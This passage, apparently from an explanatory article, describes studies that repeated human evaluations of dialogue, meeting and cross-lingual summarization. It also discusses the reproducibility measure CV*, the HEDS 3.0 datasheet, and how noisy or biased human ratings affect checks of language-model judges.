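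The repeats used the same summaries and new raters who met similar requirements. *Challenges in Reproducing Human Evaluation Results for Role-Oriented Dialogue Summarization* (Ito, Fang and colleagues, 2023) came from Utrecht University, and *A Reproduction Study of the Human Evaluation of Role-Oriented Dialogue Summarization Models* (Gao, Ruan and Wan, 2023) came from Peking University. The table shows the overall scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, without and with the modification.

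| Model and summary | Original | Utrecht | Peking |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGN, customer | 0.64 → 0.66 | 0.63 → 0.64 | 0.69 → 0.71 |
| PGN, agent | 0.66 → 0.70 | 0.62 → 0.65 | 0.69 → 0.72 |
| BERT, customer | 0.69 → 0.70 | 0.70 → 0.66 | 0.71 → 0.69 |
| BERT, agent | 0.68 → 0.69 | 0.62 → 0.62 | 0.65 → 0.67 |

Both repeats found the improvement for PGN. The original gain for BERT was only 0.01 and not statistically significant, and the repeats did not reproduce it. In Utrecht, the modification made BERT's customer summaries significantly worse, so Ito and colleagues could not reproduce the conclusion that the modification generally helps. Gao and colleagues confirmed four of the original's six conclusions, including the overall benefit, though they based that one on PGN alone. The two laboratories disagree partly because they judged the same claim by different standards.

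Agreement between raters was a poor guide to whether the conclusions would hold. The Utrecht raters had an average Cohen's kappa of 0.48, the same as the original raters, but their scores supported the main conclusion less well than those of the Peking raters, whose kappa was 0.40. In the original study, raters could continue only after reaching "moderate" agreement on the first ten chats, which usually means a kappa of at least 0.41, so the Peking group would have narrowly failed. Nobody knew what Lin and colleagues would have done with a group that failed, so the Peking team and the project's organizers decided to let the raters continue whatever their kappa.

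The Utrecht scores also had a correlation of about 0.90 with the original ones. But the 32 original scores range from 0.54 to 0.87, while the modification never changed a score by more than 0.04. Two sets of scores can correlate strongly over that range and still not match on differences that small.

The published paper didn't explain how to combine the three sets of scores for the ten shared chats. Lin and colleagues had used the scores of the rater with the most expertise, but another team would have to decide for itself which rater that is. The Utrecht team tried four ways of combining the scores, and the Peking team tried five. The choice made little difference here, but it could matter more in a study where every rater scores every item.

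### The same meetings with different raters

Repeating an evaluation can also show how much its results depend on who does the rating. In a 2021 study by Feng and colleagues, four doctoral students in language processing scored summaries of ten meetings for informativeness, from 1 to 5. Lango, Schmidtová and colleagues (2024), in *ReproHum #0043-4*, repeated this with four new groups of four. The members of one group were doctoral students from outside computer science. The other three groups had studied computer science; two spoke Chinese as their first language and one spoke English. One of the Chinese-speaking groups answered all the original questions, while the other groups scored only informativeness.

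| | Original | Range over the four repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written summaries | 4.70 | 4.60–4.70 |
| HMNet, the best system | 3.52 | 2.23–3.08 |
| Four extended versions of PGN | 3.05–3.33 | 1.60–2.53 |
| Plain PGN | 2.92 | 1.53–1.90 |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.48 | 0.05–0.20 |

Every group put the human summaries first and HMNet second, and no group scored any system below plain PGN. The order of the extended versions, which were Feng and colleagues' contribution, varied between groups. No extended version was significantly better than plain PGN in any repeat, although with ten meetings only a large difference would have been significant.

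The new raters scored the human summaries about the same as the original raters did, but scored the machine summaries much lower. Lango and colleagues suspect this is because the original raters had a background in language processing, which none of the new groups had. They also mention that ChatGPT, which appeared after the original study, may have raised people's expectations. The repeat evaluations can't distinguish between these explanations.

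The fall in kappa exaggerates how much the new raters disagreed. In the first repeat, Fleiss' kappa was 0.19 but Krippendorff's alpha was 0.65 for the same ratings, presumably because alpha counts close scores as partial agreement. A team comparing its agreement with an earlier study's needs both studies' figures on a measure that suits the scale.

### How close is a close match?

Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, describe how two more evaluations of summaries were repeated. In one, seven raters picked the best and worst of four summaries that were in a different language from their source. A system's score was the share of times its summary was picked as best minus the share picked as worst. The original scores were 0.26, 0.06, −0.13 and −0.18, and a laboratory in Tianjin got 0.25, 0.08, −0.13 and −0.19.

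The other evaluation compared two systems, MemSum and NeuSum, by their average rank, where lower is better. MemSum won the original comparison by 1.38 to 1.57. It also won the first repeat, by 1.27 to 1.33, but lost the second by 1.49 to 1.46. *ReproHum #0729-04* (Mille and Lorandi, 2025), which describes the first repeat, reports low agreement between raters and is cautious about its matching result. With only two systems, chance alone would reproduce the original order half the time.

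Belz and colleagues compare repeats using CV*, which is the spread of a system's scores across the original study and its repeats, as a percentage of their mean, corrected for the small number of studies. They call values up to about 10 good, 10 to 30 medium and anything higher poor. The customer-service evaluation's values are good on all three dimensions (2.8 to 9.9), even though one laboratory couldn't reproduce its main conclusion. A low CV* means that a system's scores are close across studies, but small differences between systems may still not hold up.

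CV* can also depend on which end of the scale counts as zero. The published figures imply that the calculation treats the lowest possible score as zero, which turns MemSum's average ranks into 0.38, 0.27 and 0.49 and gives a CV* of 35. If rank 2 counted as zero instead, the same ratings would become 0.62, 0.73 and 0.51, and CV* would be 22, so it's safer to read CV* together with the scores and the order of the systems.

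Among the 26 evaluations that laboratories had repeated since 2023, those with more raters and fewer possible answers tended to give closer matches. Seven of the nine with a CV* below 11 offered at most three answers. The two with the highest values asked raters to count things in the text. The studies were very different, so simpler tasks may explain some of the pattern. The customer-service evaluation gave a close match despite having only three raters.

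### Counting errors in three rounds

Results can shift even when the raters stay the same. In *The Accuracy Evaluation Shared Task as a Retrospective Reproduction Study*, Thomson and Reiter (2022) re-examined ratings they had collected in three rounds for another purpose. In each round, the same three raters marked factual errors in basketball reports that neural systems had written from game statistics. An error counted if at least two raters had found it. The games differed between rounds, and the instructions became slightly clearer.

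| Average errors per report | July 2020 | January 2021 | March 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three systems | 19.6 | 20.6 | 20.7 |
| Conditional copy | 21.6 | 25.5 | 26.6 |
| Document plan | 21.9 | 17.8 | 18.9 |
| Hierarchical encoder | 15.4 | 18.4 | 16.7 |

The overall average barely changed, but the order of the systems was different in every round. Each system had only 7 to 13 reports per round, so a few reports with 50 or more errors could shift its average. Counts for single error types varied even more. For example, statements that raters couldn't check rose from 0.2 to 1.3 per report, perhaps partly because the researchers had clarified that category.

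The study shows that this procedure gives a stable total for this mix of systems, but not whether another team would find the same errors, because the raters and researchers stayed the same. Thomson and Reiter suggest showing individual errors to new raters and asking whether they agree, which would avoid penalizing people who describe the same mistake differently.

### What a team needs to repeat a study

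Belz and Thomson (2025), in *HEDS 3.0*, present the third version of the Human Evaluation Datasheet, a form for recording how a team collected its ratings. Many of its questions cover details that the teams above needed:

- **Items:** how many outputs of each system people rated, how the researchers chose them, and whether a power analysis set the number.
- **Raters:** how many there were, how the researchers recruited them, whether they were experts, whether they were paid, and whether they knew the researchers or were the researchers themselves.
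- **Preparation and checks:** what training and practice raters received, and what led the researchers to exclude a rater or a rating.
- **The task:** the exact definition and question that raters saw, the possible answers, and a link to the rating form.
- **Results:** how the researchers combined the answers, how closely raters agreed with each other, and how closely they agreed with their own earlier ratings.

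The exact wording matters because two studies can use "informativeness" for different things. Lin and colleagues' raters checked how much of a reference summary a system covered, while Feng and colleagues' raters judged whether a summary contained the key information from a meeting.

Belz and Thomson recommend filling in the form and registering it publicly before collecting any ratings. Readers can then see whether the researchers decided how to combine scores before or after they knew the results. The form takes time to fill in, especially the first time, but much of it is multiple-choice, and the finished version can go straight into a paper's appendix.

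The datasheet has no separate question about whether raters discussed their disagreements, so a team that held a second round should describe it under the question about how it combined the answers. Other teams also need the individual ratings. Belz and colleagues didn't have all the original ratings, so they could not compare some original studies with their repeats item by item.

### Human ratings as a check on automatic judges

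Researchers increasingly let a language model score summaries and use human ratings to show that the model can be trusted. The survey *Illusions of the Gold Standard* found through automatic screening that the share of its papers on long machine-written text that included human evaluation fell from 61% in 2023 to 43% in 2025. About half of the 284 papers that people read in full used a language model as a judge, and a fifth of the papers that did so used it for some qualities that no person had rated.

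The survey also measured how often papers had people and a model rate the same quality, so that their ratings could be compared. At EMNLP, a large conference, 4% of papers did this in 2023, 30% in 2024 and 12% in 2025. The share more than halved in the last year, although the survey describes the trend as a rise. The year-to-year changes are uncertain because a language model extracted these figures, and it was right on only 76% of test papers for this question. Among the papers that people reviewed by hand, those that used human ratings to check a model didn't report their methods noticeably better than the rest.

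Random noise in human ratings makes a judge look worse than it is. If the raters' errors are unrelated to the judge's, then:

observed correlation = correlation with perfectly reliable ratings × √reliability of the human scores

Suppose a judge's scores would correlate at 0.8 with perfectly reliable ratings. If two raters' scores correlate at 0.2, the average of three raters has a reliability of 0.43, and the judge's observed correlation with that average is only 0.52. If the raters' scores correlate at 0.6, the judge's observed correlation is 0.72. A reader who saw these two correlations in separate studies might think the second study had a better judge. If researchers test two judges on the same ratings, noise lowers both judges' correlations in the same way, but it also makes a real difference between them harder to detect.

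Bias is harder to notice because it can favour a worse judge. Suppose raters miss 20 of the 60 unfaithful sentences in a set and label everything else correctly. A perfect judge flags all 60, but 20 of these count as false alarms, so only 67% of its flags appear correct. A judge that misses the same 20 gets a perfect score.

The choice of raters can matter just as much. Feng and colleagues' raters gave the machine-written meeting summaries an average of 3.2 for informativeness, while the new groups' averages ranged from 1.7 to 2.4. A judge that gave these summaries an average of 2 would seem far too harsh compared with the original ratings but about right compared with the later ones. A team that checks a judge against one group of raters therefore needs to describe those raters and ideally test the judge against a second group.

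Researchers also use automatic judges to check human ratings. When two groups of raters disagreed, Belz and colleagues gave language models the same task to see which group's result was more typical. For MemSum and NeuSum, the models' results agreed with the original study, by an average rank of 1.33 to 1.35. Belz and colleagues don't treat this as proof that the dissenting raters did poor work. If researchers discarded ratings because language models disagreed with them, then tested a similar model against the remaining ratings, they would overstate how well it agrees with human raters.
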